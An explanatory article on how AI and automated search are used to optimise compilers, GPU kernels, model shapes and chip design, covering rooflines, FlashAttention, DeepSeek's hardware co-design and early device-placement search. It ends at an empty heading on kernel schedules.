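# How AI systems are used to optimise the software and chips they run on

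## From a training program to a chip

AI models run on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Several layers of software connect a model's code to an accelerator's circuits. For years specialists tuned these layers largely by hand, because a small inefficiency repeated billions of times a day wastes a lot of electricity and hardware. Engineers now use AI for parts of this work, including rewriting training code, planning how to spread a computation over a chip, writing the low-level programs that run there and proposing circuits for the next chip. Faster software and better chips make later models cheaper to train and run, so this optimisation can also affect how fast AI improves.

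### One matrix multiplication, layer by layer

A neural network learns in a training loop, a program that repeatedly feeds data to the model, measures its error and adjusts its weights (the numbers that make up the model). Most of the computation is matrix multiplication. *AutoKernel* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) puts its share at 60 to 80% of GPU time for large transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

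OpenXLA's *XLA:GPU Architecture Overview*, the documentation of an open-source compiler, uses one such multiplication as its example. A programmer writes one line in JAX, a Python library for numerical computing: `-((a @ b) * 0.125)`. The line multiplies matrix a by matrix b, divides the result by eight and flips its sign. In a training loop, a might hold data and b the weights. In this example, a has 1,024 rows and 512 columns, and b has 512 rows and 2,048 columns. Their product has about 2.1 million entries, each the sum of 512 products, so computing it takes about 2.1 billion operations, counting multiplications and additions separately.

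JAX turns the line into a computational graph, the network of mathematical operations and the data passing between them. This graph has only four operations: convert `a` from 8-bit integers to a 16-bit format, multiply the matrices, multiply by the constant, and negate the result. A full language model produces the same kind of graph, with far more operations. The graph doesn't yet depend on a particular chip.

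The compiler is the software that turns the graph into runnable code and a schedule for a given chip. OpenXLA's *XLA architecture* describes a compiler that works in three steps. It first makes improvements that help on any hardware, such as removing duplicate calculations, then makes improvements specific to the target chip, and finally emits machine code. The compiler also decides many details that the programmer didn't specify, such as whether a matrix is stored in memory row by row or column by column and, for a model that spans many chips, which chip holds which piece.

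The compiler produces a set of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, or a few fused ones, on an accelerator. OpenXLA's engineers consider fusion their compiler's most important optimisation, and the example shows why. If each of the four operations in the example line ran as its own kernel, each would read its input from the accelerator's main memory and write its output back, moving about 26 MB in total. A fused kernel moves about 7 MB, because it reads a and b once, keeps the intermediate values in small, fast memories beside the arithmetic units, and writes only the final result to main memory.

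For common operations the compiler can instead call a kernel from Nvidia's own libraries, which is reliably fast but often rules out fusion. In this example the compiler generates a single fused kernel through Triton, a language for GPU programming, and sets a tile size of 64 by 64 by 64. The kernel cuts the matrices into tiles so that each piece fits in fast memory. At this size the result divides into 512 tiles, and the kernel builds up each one in eight steps. Much of kernel writing consists of choices like tile size. Larger tiles reuse more of the data they load but take up more of the limited fast memory, and the best size differs from chip to chip.

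*How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind engineers, describes how a TPU's circuits multiply two matrices. The chip copies blocks of both matrices from main memory into on-chip memory, and from there into a grid of 128 by 128 multipliers. The weights stay in the grid while the data stream through it. Each cell multiplies its weight by the incoming data value, adds the sum from the cell above and passes the total down. A full grid multiplies an 8-by-128 block of data by a 128-by-128 block of weights every eight clock cycles, while the chip loads the next blocks from memory. A matrix narrower than 128 leaves part of the grid idle, so the model dimensions chosen in the training program can affect how much of the chip is used.

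Kernels get so much attention because they are where these layers meet. Yu, Zang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* that the quality of the kernels often determines a whole system's speed and cost more than the chip's peak performance does. They also point out that a good kernel tends to suit one chip and one workload. Engineers therefore have to optimise the same operations again for each new generation of hardware.

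### Making the chip

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides the process from a blank whiteboard to volume production into thirteen stages, which together take several years. EDA, or electronic design automation, is the software engineers use to design chips. Seven of the thirteen stages matter most here.

Engineers first design the chip's architecture. They decide what units it will have, how much memory sits beside them and how the parts communicate, and they simulate the alternatives.

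They then describe the logic in register-transfer level code, or RTL, usually in a language called SystemVerilog. RTL looks like software, but each statement describes a piece of hardware, and all the pieces operate at once. Only about 20 to 30% of the RTL in a typical large chip is new. The rest consists of ready-made blocks that the company licenses or reuses.

Verification checks that the RTL does what the designers intended. Engineers simulate the design on millions of random but legal inputs and measure how much of it the tests have exercised. They also use formal verification, which proves that a property holds for every possible input. Such a proof covers only the property that someone wrote down, and the method struggles with large blocks of arithmetic. Wong and colleagues estimate that verification takes up to 70% of a project's effort. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design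 Verification* (2026) cites an industry study in which projects averaged over 14 verification engineers at peak, compared with about 12 designers, who also spent about half their time on verification.

When the tests reach their targets, the team freezes the RTL and moves on to physical design, which turns the logic into a manufacturable layout. Software translates the RTL into logic gates from the factory's catalogue, places the gates on the chip and routes the wires between them. Engineers have to trade off power, performance and area (PPA). A faster circuit usually needs larger gates, which take up more space and use more power. In a chip that runs at 3 GHz, a signal has 333 picoseconds to travel from one register to the next, through every gate and wire on its path (Reddi and Tschand, 2024, *Week 11 Part 1*, notes for a Harvard course). Speeding up one path can slow another, and engineers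 may need months to make every path in a complex design fast enough.

At tape-out, the team sends the finished design for fabrication. The first chips arrive 8 to 12 weeks later according to Wong and colleagues, or three to six months later according to Reddi and Tschand. Deployment then takes further months of testing, packaging, writing drivers and installing machines in data centres. The first version of a chip rarely goes into production. Some faults need only a change to the wiring layers, but for a serious one the team has to return to design and verification. One set of masks (the stencils for printing the circuit) costs tens of millions of dollars on an advanced process.

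### What can change in hours and what takes years

The layers differ enormously in how quickly someone can try an idea, see the result and take it back.

| Layer | What one trial requires | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Training loop, graph, compiler settings | Edit, recompile, run | Seconds to hours |
| Kernel | Edit, compile, test, time on the chip | About 90 seconds in AutoKernel |
| RTL and physical design before tape-out | Simulate, or rerun the layout tools | Hours to days per attempt, months in all |
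| Manufactured chip | New masks, new wafers, new tests | Months for a fix, years for a new design |

Measuring how a change to training code affects its speed is quick, but finding out whether the change harms a large model can take a long training run.

These times determine how much feedback an AI system gets. Jaber and Jaber built an agent (a language model that works in steps with tools) that runs 300 to 400 kernel experiments in a night. For chip design, Reddi and Tschand report that Mark Ren of Nvidia thinks an agent using chip-design tools might manage one or two iterations a day. Chip design also has less training data, because companies keep their designs secret. AI can still be used there, but a method that needs thousands of quick attempts has to rely on simulations and estimates rather than finished chips.

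The FPGA is an important exception because engineers can reconfigure its circuits after manufacture, though it runs at a much lower clock speed than other chips. According to the Chinese news report *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (凤凰网, 2026), the start-up Architect Labs runs an AI-designed accelerator on an FPGA and can regenerate, re-verify and redeploy most of the accelerator within 48 hours of a change to the specification.

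### The roofline

How much could better software gain on a given chip? Engineers answer with the roofline, the highest speed a kernel can reach, given the chip's peak arithmetic rate and its memory bandwidth:

attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic rate, memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

"Operations per byte" is the number of calculations the kernel performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. A kernel with few operations per byte is memory-bound, meaning the chip's arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for data, and a kernel with many is compute-bound. The boundary between the two is the chip's peak calculation rate divided by its memory bandwidth. OpenXLA's *Roofline Model Tool* calls this value the ridge point, and ATPESC's *Tools Roofline* (2026), a set of training slides from Argonne National Laboratory, calls it machine balance.

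The JAX line from earlier makes a good first case. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* gives Nvidia's H100 a peak of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and a bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s, so its ridge point is about 295 operations per byte. As four separate kernels, the line does about 84 operations per byte and needs at least 7.7 microseconds. Fused, it does about 315, which puts it just past the ridge point, and the minimum falls to 2.2 microseconds. The amount of arithmetic is the same in both cases. (This assumes that all the traffic goes to main memory. A real chip's caches would absorb some of it, so the actual gain would be smaller.)

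Generating text is a harder case. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Jalapeño chip has a peak of 13.4 petaflops (13.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) on 4-bit numbers and a bandwidth of 15.4 TB/s. The chip's ridge point is therefore 13.4 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (15.4 × 10¹²), or about 870 operations per byte.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip reads the weights from memory and uses each one in one multiplication and one addition. A 4-bit weight occupies half a byte, so two operations per weight make four operations per byte. Reading 15.4 trillion bytes per second, the chip can perform at most about 62 trillion operations per second for one user, roughly 0.5% of its peak.

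The remedy is to serve many users at once. The chip reads each weight once and applies it to every user's next token, so a batch of B users gives 4B operations per byte, which reaches 870 at about 218 users. The threshold is similar on quite different hardware. How To Scale Your Model derives about 240 tokens for one of Google's TPUs at 16 bits and 243 at 8 bits. Halving the size of the numbers doubles the operations per byte, but on that chip it also doubles the peak arithmetic rate, so the threshold barely changes.

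The calculation leaves out activations (the intermediate values that pass between layers) and the cached context (the stored record of each user's conversation). Omitting the context makes the result too optimistic. Users share the weights but each has a separate context, so a larger batch adds more context to read without increasing the operations per byte for that part of the work. Long conversations can therefore remain memory-bound however many users the operator adds.

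Unlike when it generates text, a model reading a prompt can process all of the tokens together. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) describes prompt processing as heavy on computation and text generation as limited more by memory bandwidth. An optimisation for one may therefore not help the other much.

The roofline is also a check on claims of large speedups. A kernel that runs at 80% of its roofline can become at most 1.25 times faster unless it moves fewer bytes, performs fewer operations, or runs on a different chip. If a reported speed is above the roofline, either the measurement is wrong or the kernel is skipping work.

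### Amdahl's law

A kernel is only one part of a program, and a large gain in one part can be a small gain overall. Amdahl's law gives the relation. If a share f of the running time becomes s times faster, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. Suppose a training step takes 100 milliseconds, of which one kernel accounts for 20, and an agent makes that kernel twice as fast. Then f is 0.2 and s is 2, the step takes 90 milliseconds, and the whole program runs about 1.11 times faster. Even a kernel that took no time at all would bring the gain only to 1.25. Jaber and Jaber's system uses the law to decide which kernel to work on first.

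The same reasoning applies to a chip project. If verification takes 70% of the effort, a tool that eliminated all the other work would reduce the total effort by only 30%. The chip also spends weeks in the factory, and better design software does not shorten that time.

### The loop, and four questions about it

In all the cases in the following sections, a model improves the software or chip that it or its successors run on, forming a loop. Developers describe their own work this way. OpenAI (2026) wrote of its first chip that "the same models served to users are helping improve the infrastructure" for future models, and the chip-design company Ricursive Intelligence writes of "closing the loop between AI and the hardware that fuels it" in *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model*.

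The loop runs much faster for software than for chips. Within a day, a better kernel can speed up the model that wrote it, but a better circuit takes a year or more to reach a data centre, and by then the developer has probably replaced the model that proposed it. Some cases fit the definition only loosely, because the optimiser is a small specialised network and the models that benefit are different and much larger.

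"AI designed it" can describe anything from a suggestion that an engineer rewrote to a change that no person read. Four questions help to tell such cases apart:

- Who set the goal? Someone has to choose the kernel or circuit to improve and the measure of success, and that choice may contain much of the expertise.
- Who proposed the change? It may have been a language model, a conventional search program, or an engineer working from a model's suggestions.
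- What checked it? A test on selected inputs, a mathematical proof, a simulation and a measurement on a working chip give quite different assurance.
- Who decided to use it? A program can accept a change automatically within an experiment while a person still controls what goes into a product.

In AutoKernel, for instance, people set the goal and wrote 909 lines of instructions for the agent. The agent proposes each edit, and a fixed test program checks the kernel for correctness in five ways and then times it. The system keeps the edit only if it makes the kernel more than 1% faster. The people who run a working model decide whether to use the finished kernel in it.

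## How engineers fit models to chips and chips to models

Engineers were fitting models to chips by hand long before AI was involved. They call it co-design when they choose the model, the software and the chip together so that each suits the others. People set the goals, proposed the changes and decided what to use, so what they achieved is the baseline for judging what AI adds. Most of their work has been adapting models and training code to existing chips.

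### Layer sizes

The easiest adaptation is to choose layer sizes that fill the chip's matrix units. A GPU divides the result of a matrix multiplication into tiles and does the same amount of arithmetic for each, even one that is nearly empty. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* gives an example with 128-by-128 tiles. A 256-by-256 result fills exactly four tiles. Adding one column raises the number to six, and two of those tiles hold only one useful column each. The GPU therefore does 50% more arithmetic when the program needs only 0.39% more.

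Tiles also run in waves. The A100, an Nvidia GPU from 2020, has 108 processors. In another of Nvidia's examples, each processor takes one tile at a time. A matrix 1,536 columns wide gives 108 tiles, which the chip finishes in one wave. At 1,544 columns there are 117 tiles, so nine run in a second wave while 99 processors sit idle. Widening the matrix by half a percent therefore roughly doubles the running time.

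In *The Case for Co-Designing Model Architectures with Hardware*, Anthony, Hatef and colleagues (2024) studied these effects in whole language models. A transformer's attention layers (described below) split their width among parallel "heads". The 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 has a width of 2,560 and 32 heads, so each head is 80 wide, but the A100 works best with multiples of 64. Cutting the number of heads to 20 makes each one 128 wide, and the team reports a speedup of 1.18 times from reshaping the model. They acknowledge that having fewer heads may reduce accuracy somewhat.

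At least five later model families, including OPT and Pythia, had copied the original shape. Researchers like to reuse published settings to make comparisons cleaner, so an inefficient choice became the standard. Anthony and colleagues also cite the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who made a small training program 25% faster by adding 47 unused entries to its vocabulary, which raised the total from 50,257 to 50,304, the next multiple of 64.

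The right shape for a model depends on the machine. The Summit supercomputer has six GPUs in each node (one server in a cluster), which favours layer widths divisible by six. Those widths are awkward for anyone who later runs the model on nodes with eight GPUs, which are more common.

### FlashAttention

Attention is the part of a transformer that lets each token use information from the others. For a text of N tokens, each head computes an N-by-N table of scores. It then applies softmax to each row, taking the exponential of every score and dividing it by the total of the row's exponentials. The results are the weights for averaging the "value" vectors. At 8,192 tokens the table has 67 million entries per head, or 134 MB at 16 bits. A straightforward program writes this table to main memory and reads it back more than once, which makes attention memory-bound.

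FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, never writes the table out. It processes the scores in tiles that fit in on-chip memory. The obstacle is softmax, which seems to need the whole row at once: the total for the division, and the largest score, which the program subtracts from every score to keep the exponentials from overflowing. FlashAttention gets round this with three running quantities for each row: the largest score so far (m), the sum of exponentials so far (ℓ) and the unfinished output (O). For each new block of scores it computes

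m_new = max(m_old, largest score in the block)

ℓ_new = e^(m_old − m_new) × ℓ_old + sum of e^(score − m_new)

O_new = e^(m_old − m_new) × O_old + sum of e^(score − m_new) × value

and then discards the scores. If the largest score was 2 and the next block contains a 5, the program multiplies its earlier totals by e^(−3), about 0.05, and carries on. After the last block it divides O by ℓ. The answer is the same as before, apart from rounding. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, puts the gain at two to three times the speed of a standard PyTorch implementation.

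Each later version adapted to new hardware or made fuller use of existing hardware. The second (2023) divided the work along the length of the text to keep more of the GPU busy. The third (2024) used new features of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, to overlap data movement, softmax and matrix multiplication. That code could not run unchanged on the next generation, Blackwell, which doesn't support Hopper's matrix instructions.

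Blackwell also moved the bottleneck. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) counts the clock cycles needed for one tile of 128 by 128 scores with heads 128 wide. Blackwell's B200 performs 8,192 matrix operations per cycle in each processor, twice as many as Hopper, so the matrix work takes 1,024 cycles. The unit that computes exponentials still computes only 16 per cycle, so the tile's 16,384 exponentials also take 1,024 cycles. On Hopper the matrix work would have taken 2,048 cycles, and the exponentials could run alongside it without adding time.

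The team found two ways to reduce the work done by the exponential unit and in the steps around it. Their kernel computes 10 to 25% of the exponentials on the ordinary arithmetic units, using a cubic polynomial. The polynomial is off by up to 0.009%, but rounding to 16 bits already introduces errors of up to 0.39%, so the approximation adds almost nothing to the total error. The kernel also skips the rescaling step unless the largest score has risen enough to change the totals by a factor of more than 256, and the final division corrects for the steps it skipped.

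FlashAttention-4 reaches up to 1,613 trillion operations per second, 71% of the B200's peak. It is up to 1.3 times as fast as cuDNN, Nvidia's own library, and up to 2.7 times as fast as a version written in Triton. The maximum speedup therefore about doubles when the baseline is Triton instead of cuDNN, and the choice of baseline matters in the same way when interpreting reports of AI-written kernels.

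Under the roofline model, a kernel running at 71% of peak can get at most 1.4 times faster, and later gains have been small. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) replaced the running maximum with a fixed shift where possible. The resulting kernel beat FlashAttention-4 by 7.3% on average over 24 test cases, but it was 1.5% slower in the forward pass when each token attends only to earlier ones, as in most language models. Many programmers used coding assistants by 2026, so the FlashAttention versions up to 2024 are a better baseline for human work.

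### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published one of the fullest accounts of a single model's co-design. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes training on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had weakened to comply with export rules. Nvidia mainly cut the bandwidth of NVLink, the connection between GPUs in the same node, from 900 to 400 GB/s.

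Slow links matter a great deal for this model because it is a mixture of experts. Most of its 671 billion parameters sit in subnetworks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them, so only 37 billion parameters process any one token. Training takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token. But the experts are spread over many GPUs, so the GPUs have to send tokens to one another over the links.

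In the layout that the team describes, each layer's 256 routed experts sit on eight nodes of eight GPUs, and each token goes to eight of the experts. A GPU can send about 160 GB/s over NVLink within its node but only about 40 GB/s over InfiniBand, the network between nodes. The software sends a token once to each node that holds one of its experts, then passes it over NVLink to the right GPUs, so traffic on the slower network depends on how many nodes the token visits. The team changed the router so that a token's experts could sit on at most four nodes. If the router chose at random, a token would reach 5.3 of the eight nodes on average, so the limit saves about a quarter of the traffic in a typical case and half in the worst case. However, it also means the router can't always pick the experts it scores highest.

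The team also changed the training loop to avoid splitting single matrix multiplications across GPUs, which needs fast NVLink, and to overlap communication for one part of a batch with computation for another.

Their other large change was to do much of the training arithmetic in FP8, a format with 8 bits per number, instead of the usual 16-bit format, BF16. FP8 halves the memory traffic for those numbers and about doubles the H800's peak arithmetic rate. But an 8-bit number covers only a small range of sizes, so software has to store a scale factor with each group of numbers. If the group is large, one outlier stretches the scale and pushes the small values towards zero, so the team used small groups of 128 values for activations and blocks of 128 by 128 for weights.

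Another limit of the chip is that Hopper's matrix units keep only 13 fraction bits of the running sum when they add up 8-bit products. The lost digits can destabilise the training of a large model. The team's kernels had to move partial sums out of the matrix units to apply the scale factors and add with more precision, which used up some of the time that FP8 saved.

Zhao and colleagues tested FP8 on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters and found a relative loss of accuracy below 0.25% compared with BF16. The full model was too expensive to train twice, so nobody knows exactly what FP8 cost or saved at that scale. They also report these measurements:

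- The model's attention layers compress the cached context to 70 KB per token, compared with 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B.
- Training used about 44% of the chips' peak arithmetic rate and processed 273 billion tokens a day. The 44% is relative to the 16-bit peak. Since much of the arithmetic ran in 8 bits, the true share of what the chips could do was lower.
- An extra module that guesses the token after next is right 80 to 90% of the time, which makes text generation about 1.8 times faster.

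The team also calculated how much the network limits the speed of text generation. With 32 tokens per GPU, each going to nine experts (one of which serves every token), a 50 GB/s link needs 121 microseconds per layer to send the data out and back. Over 61 layers, and counting two overlapping batches, that comes to 14.8 milliseconds per token, or at most 67 tokens per second for each user. With the 900 GB/s links in Nvidia's GB200 racks, the limit would be about 1,200 tokens per second. These are theoretical limits, and the team didn't test the higher one.

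After working around the chip's limitations, the engineers told manufacturers they would have preferred matrix units that add with full 32-bit precision and apply scale factors themselves. They also wanted separate hardware for network traffic, because up to 20 of each GPU's processors were moving data during training instead of computing.

### What DeepSeek changed next

A year later, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) dropped one of these compromises, the limit on how many nodes a token can visit. The company's engineers wrote a fused kernel that divides the experts into waves. While the chip computes one wave, it receives the tokens for the next and sends back the results of the previous one. The kernel runs 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong unfused versions on general text-generation workloads, and the team tested the scheme on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

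Their analysis resembles the roofline, with the network in place of memory. Each time a token visits an expert, the chip performs 6hd operations and the network carries 3h bytes, where h is the model's width and d is the expert's. Communication disappears behind computation if

peak arithmetic rate ÷ network bandwidth ≤ 6hd ÷ 3h = 2d

For the larger V4 model, 2d is 6,144 operations per byte. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second therefore needs about 163 GB/s, and extra bandwidth helps little. The team advises chip makers to aim for this balance rather than keep adding bandwidth. They also ask for more headroom in the power supply, because a kernel that keeps every part of the chip busy can hit the power limit and slow the chip down.

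The V4 models store their experts' weights in only 4 bits. Current chips multiply 4-bit by 8-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit by 8-bit, so for now the format only saves memory. *DeepSeek-V4* notes that future hardware could in theory do the 4-bit by 8-bit multiplication a third more efficiently, so the format is partly a bet on future chips. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model trained to also keep its cached context in 4 bits and share it between layers. The part of the cache that grows with the conversation is down to 890 bytes per token.

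### What chip makers changed for models

At least two features of recent Nvidia chips address problems that model builders had described. One is scaling inside the matrix units. According to NVIDIA's *Blackwell SM100 GEMMs*, a page of programming documentation, Blackwell's matrix instructions can apply a separate scale factor to every 16 or 32 values. DeepSeek's engineers had built similar scaling in software, with larger groups of values sharing each factor. Their paper, by Zhao and colleagues, didn't cause the change, because it already cites Blackwell as an example of what they want. Nvidia probably anticipated a need shared by many developers of low-precision models.

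The other feature is faster exponentials. The B300, part of the Blackwell Ultra generation, computes 32 per cycle in each processor, compared with 16 on the B200. Nvidia presents this as a direct remedy for the softmax bottleneck in attention and reports about 35% more throughput for the forward pass in 8-bit arithmetic. The bottleneck was worst at low precision. *Attn-QAT* (2026) reports that 4-bit matrix units are up to four times as fast as 16-bit ones on plain multiplications, but that attention on the B200 lost most of this advantage because exponentials were slow. Nvidia had sped up matrix multiplication for the sake of models, and then had to speed up exponentials so that attention could benefit.

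### The hardware lottery

If engineers adapt models to chips and then adapt chips to the models that succeed, an idea that suits neither may never be properly tested. Hooker (2020) named this problem in *The Hardware Lottery*. An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Sara Hooker, then at Google, drew her cases from the history of computing. Charles Babbage designed a programmable machine in 1837 but never built it, partly because he couldn't get components made precisely enough, and others had to rediscover his ideas a century later. Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors handle large matrix multiplications badly. Much of the period's specialised hardware suited a rival approach based on logic,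 as did the popular AI languages, LISP and Prolog. Neural networks took off only after researchers began using GPUs, which manufacturers had developed for graphics. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another group did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Hooker's most recent example is the capsule network, a computer vision design meant to fix known weaknesses of the standard one. Paul Barham and Michael Isard found in 2019 that its unusual operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on accelerators. Hooker worries that specialised chips make such departures increasingly hard to pursue. She estimates that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers build for models that already have customers.

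Hooker's argument is hard to test. To show that a better idea lost, one would have to know how it would have done on hardware that suited it, and Hooker herself says this is hard to model. Capsule networks may have failed because they weren't very good. Her main example, neural networks, can also support a milder conclusion, since they did win in the end and the industry then rebuilt its chips around them. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), an essay on the history of language research, adds that researchers also influence hardware, because they can write algorithms for hardware that isn't available yet and so help create a market for it.

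I think the later record supports the part of Hooker's claim that concerns cost.

DeepSeek's engineers devised an 8-bit number format based on logarithms. In tests on models of about 7 billion parameters, it made training more accurate than the standard 8-bit formats did. But they dropped it because Hopper GPUs compute logarithms and exponentials too slowly, and the conversion could have added an overhead of 50 to 100% to communication.

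Fitting a model to one chip can also make it harder to run efficiently on others. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running the smaller V4 model on an older AMD accelerator that has no 4-bit matrix units, so the software has to unpack the 4-bit weights as the model runs. This unpacking is one of the main sources of overhead.

Other evidence suggests that a design can recover from losing the lottery. DeepSeek removed its routing limit within one generation of models through better software. Hooker predicted that chips would soon support finer-grained low-precision formats, and Blackwell now does. But both cases concern improvements to the kind of model that already dominates. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the harder case of text diffusion models, which refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token. If chips built for today's transformers run diffusion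 models poorly, developers may never spend enough on them to find out how good they are. AI-led design could ease this problem by making unusual chips cheaper to try, or worsen it by tuning chips and software more closely to current models.

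## Experiments with automated search over graphs and accelerator designs

From about 2017 to 2022, before language models could write competitive low-level code, researchers automated some of this tuning with other kinds of search program. People defined a set of possible designs and a way to score them, and a program searched for the design with the best score. The experiments showed that these programs can beat experts' rules of thumb within a set of designs that people have defined. Learned device placement, FlexFlow, Alpa and FAST, described below, are now mainly of historical interest. The TVM compiler's search tools are still used in 2026, both as a standard of comparison and as a framework in which language models propose the next step.

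### Splitting one layer across two chips

The largest models don't fit on one chip, so someone has to decide which chip does what. To see the trade-off, suppose a single layer multiplies its input by a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of 16-bit weights, which take up 33.6 MB. Two chips each perform 1,000 trillion operations per second, and the link between them carries 100 GB/s in each direction. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token: two to compute the output, and four to work out how to adjust the weights and what error to pass back to the previous layer.

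There are two obvious ways to divide the work:

- **Split the batch.** Each chip holds all the weights and processes half the tokens. The chips must then add up their adjustments to the weights, so each sends the other 33.6 MB, however many tokens there are.
- **Split the weights.** Each chip holds half the matrix's columns and processes every token. It sends the other chip its half of the output, and later its contribution to the error for the layer's input. That comes to 12,288 bytes per token.

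| Time in microseconds (arithmetic + communication) | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | 103 | 1,649 |
| Two chips, split the batch | 52 + 336 = 388 | 825 + 336 = 1,161 |
| Two chips, split the weights | 52 + 126 = 178 | 825 + 2,013 = 2,838 |

With the small batch, using a second chip only makes the layer slower. With the large batch, splitting the batch across the two chips makes the layer 1.4 times faster, while splitting the weights makes it much slower. The fastest option for each batch size would be the same even if the chips could overlap communication perfectly with arithmetic.

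The choice also depends on the neighbouring layers. If the next layer splits its weights by rows instead of columns, each chip already has the half of the input it needs, so the chips can skip one exchange. A real model has thousands of operations that interact like this.

### Placing and splitting whole graphs

In *Device Placement Optimization with Reinforcement Learning*, Mirhoseini, Pham and colleagues (2017), then at Google, trained a small neural network to assign each operation in a graph to a processor. They first merged the operations into groups by hand, which reduced Inception-V3, an image classifier, from 31,180 operations to 83 groups. With one CPU and four GPUs to choose from, there were still 5⁸³ possible placements, or about 10⁵⁸.

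The search used reinforcement learning to minimise the measured time of one training step. The network generated several placements, the machines ran each one, and training made the faster-than-average placements more likely.

On four GPUs, the learned placement ran a translation model 20.6% faster than the experts' placement, and Inception-V3 19% faster than a single GPU. For a recurrent language model, the method put everything on one GPU, as in the small-batch column above. This was more than twice as fast as the experts' placement, but the team recorded a gain of 0% because it only matched the obvious alternative of using one GPU.

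The search took 12 to 27 hours on up to 160 machines, and the resulting placement cut the translation model's full training time on one machine from 230 to 166 hours. If the search kept all 160 machines busy, it would have taken at least 30 such training runs to save as much machine time as the search used. The network also had to start learning again for each new graph. *Placeto* (2019) tried to fix this by training a policy that could also work on similar graphs.

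FlexFlow, described by Jia, Zaharia and Aiken (2018) in *Beyond Data and Model Parallelism for Deep Neural Networks*, greatly reduced the computation needed for the search by replacing most of the measurements with a simulator. It measured each type of operation once for each input size and combined the times to predict how long a whole step would take. It also widened the search space, because it could split each operation by training example, by position within an example (such as the height of an image) or by weights, and could run different operations on different devices.

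The program started from a known or random plan and changed one operation at a time. It always accepted a change that made the simulated step faster, and it accepted a change that made the step slower with probability e^(−β × extra time), where β is a constant. Accepting some slower plans let it move on from plans that no single change would improve.

FlexFlow's plans trained five of six test networks 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast as the standard and expert-designed plans. For the sixth, ResNet-101, FlexFlow found roughly the plan that engineers already used. Its plans were also 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as those of Mirhoseini and colleagues, and it found them in 14 to 40 seconds on one machine. But Jia and colleagues knew of no public version of the earlier program, so they compared against published placements, and they attribute the gain to their larger search space. The result is therefore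 weak evidence about which search method is better.

The simulator's predictions were within 30% of the measured times. The search only needed to rank the plans, not predict their exact speeds, and the simulator ranked them correctly in the team's tests. It assumed that an operation's running time doesn't depend on the data, which was reasonable for the networks of 2018. The assumption fails for mixture-of-experts models, because the router can send many tokens to one chip and few to another.

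Alpa combined more kinds of splitting and relied on classical optimisation. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Alpa*, divided the problem into two levels. At the lower level, a solver picks a split for every operation to minimise the total communication, including the cost of rearranging data between neighbours. It can ignore the arithmetic because every permitted split divides the heavy operations evenly. At the upper level, another algorithm cuts the model into consecutive stages and gives each stage its own group of chips. The chips process a batch in B small pieces, like cars on an assembly line, and the objective is the total time:

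T = (sum of all stage times) + (B − 1) × (slowest stage time)

With four stages of 10 milliseconds each and 16 pieces, T is 40 + 15 × 10 = 190 milliseconds. If one stage takes 20 milliseconds, T rises to 50 + 15 × 20 = 350 milliseconds. One slow stage can leave the other chips idle most of the time, so the algorithm tries to balance the stages.

Zheng and colleagues tested Alpa on up to 64 GPUs with three kinds of model:

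- For GPT-3-style language models, Alpa matched or slightly beat Megatron-LM, a system that specialists had built for exactly those models. Alpa's plans closely resembled the best manual ones.
- For mixture-of-experts models, it was 3.5 times as fast as the DeepSpeed system on two nodes and 9.7 times as fast on four. DeepSpeed's version had no way to divide the model into stages, so it sent too much data over the slow links between nodes.
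- For Wide-ResNet, an image classifier with very uneven layers, no manual plan existed. On 16 GPUs, Alpa split the batch in the early layers, where the data are larger than the weights, and found a more complicated split for the last ones.

Alpa's gains were largest on models that experts had worked on least. On the model they had studied most, it mainly saved them the work of finding a plan. That is still useful, since planning for a 39-billion-parameter model took 40 minutes, compared with weeks of training. However, Alpa did not account for the time needed to send data between stages, and it did not overlap communication with arithmetic, a technique central to DeepSeek's later manual work.

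Two later systems automate narrower choices, without using a language model to propose the plan. *WLB-LLM* (2025) describes a training system that predicts how long attention will take under two ways of splitting a batch and picks the faster one as it runs. *Learning to Shard* (2025) returns to reinforcement learning to choose how many chips to use for each kind of splitting and how to divide each operation when a language model generates text.

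### Choosing kernel schedules

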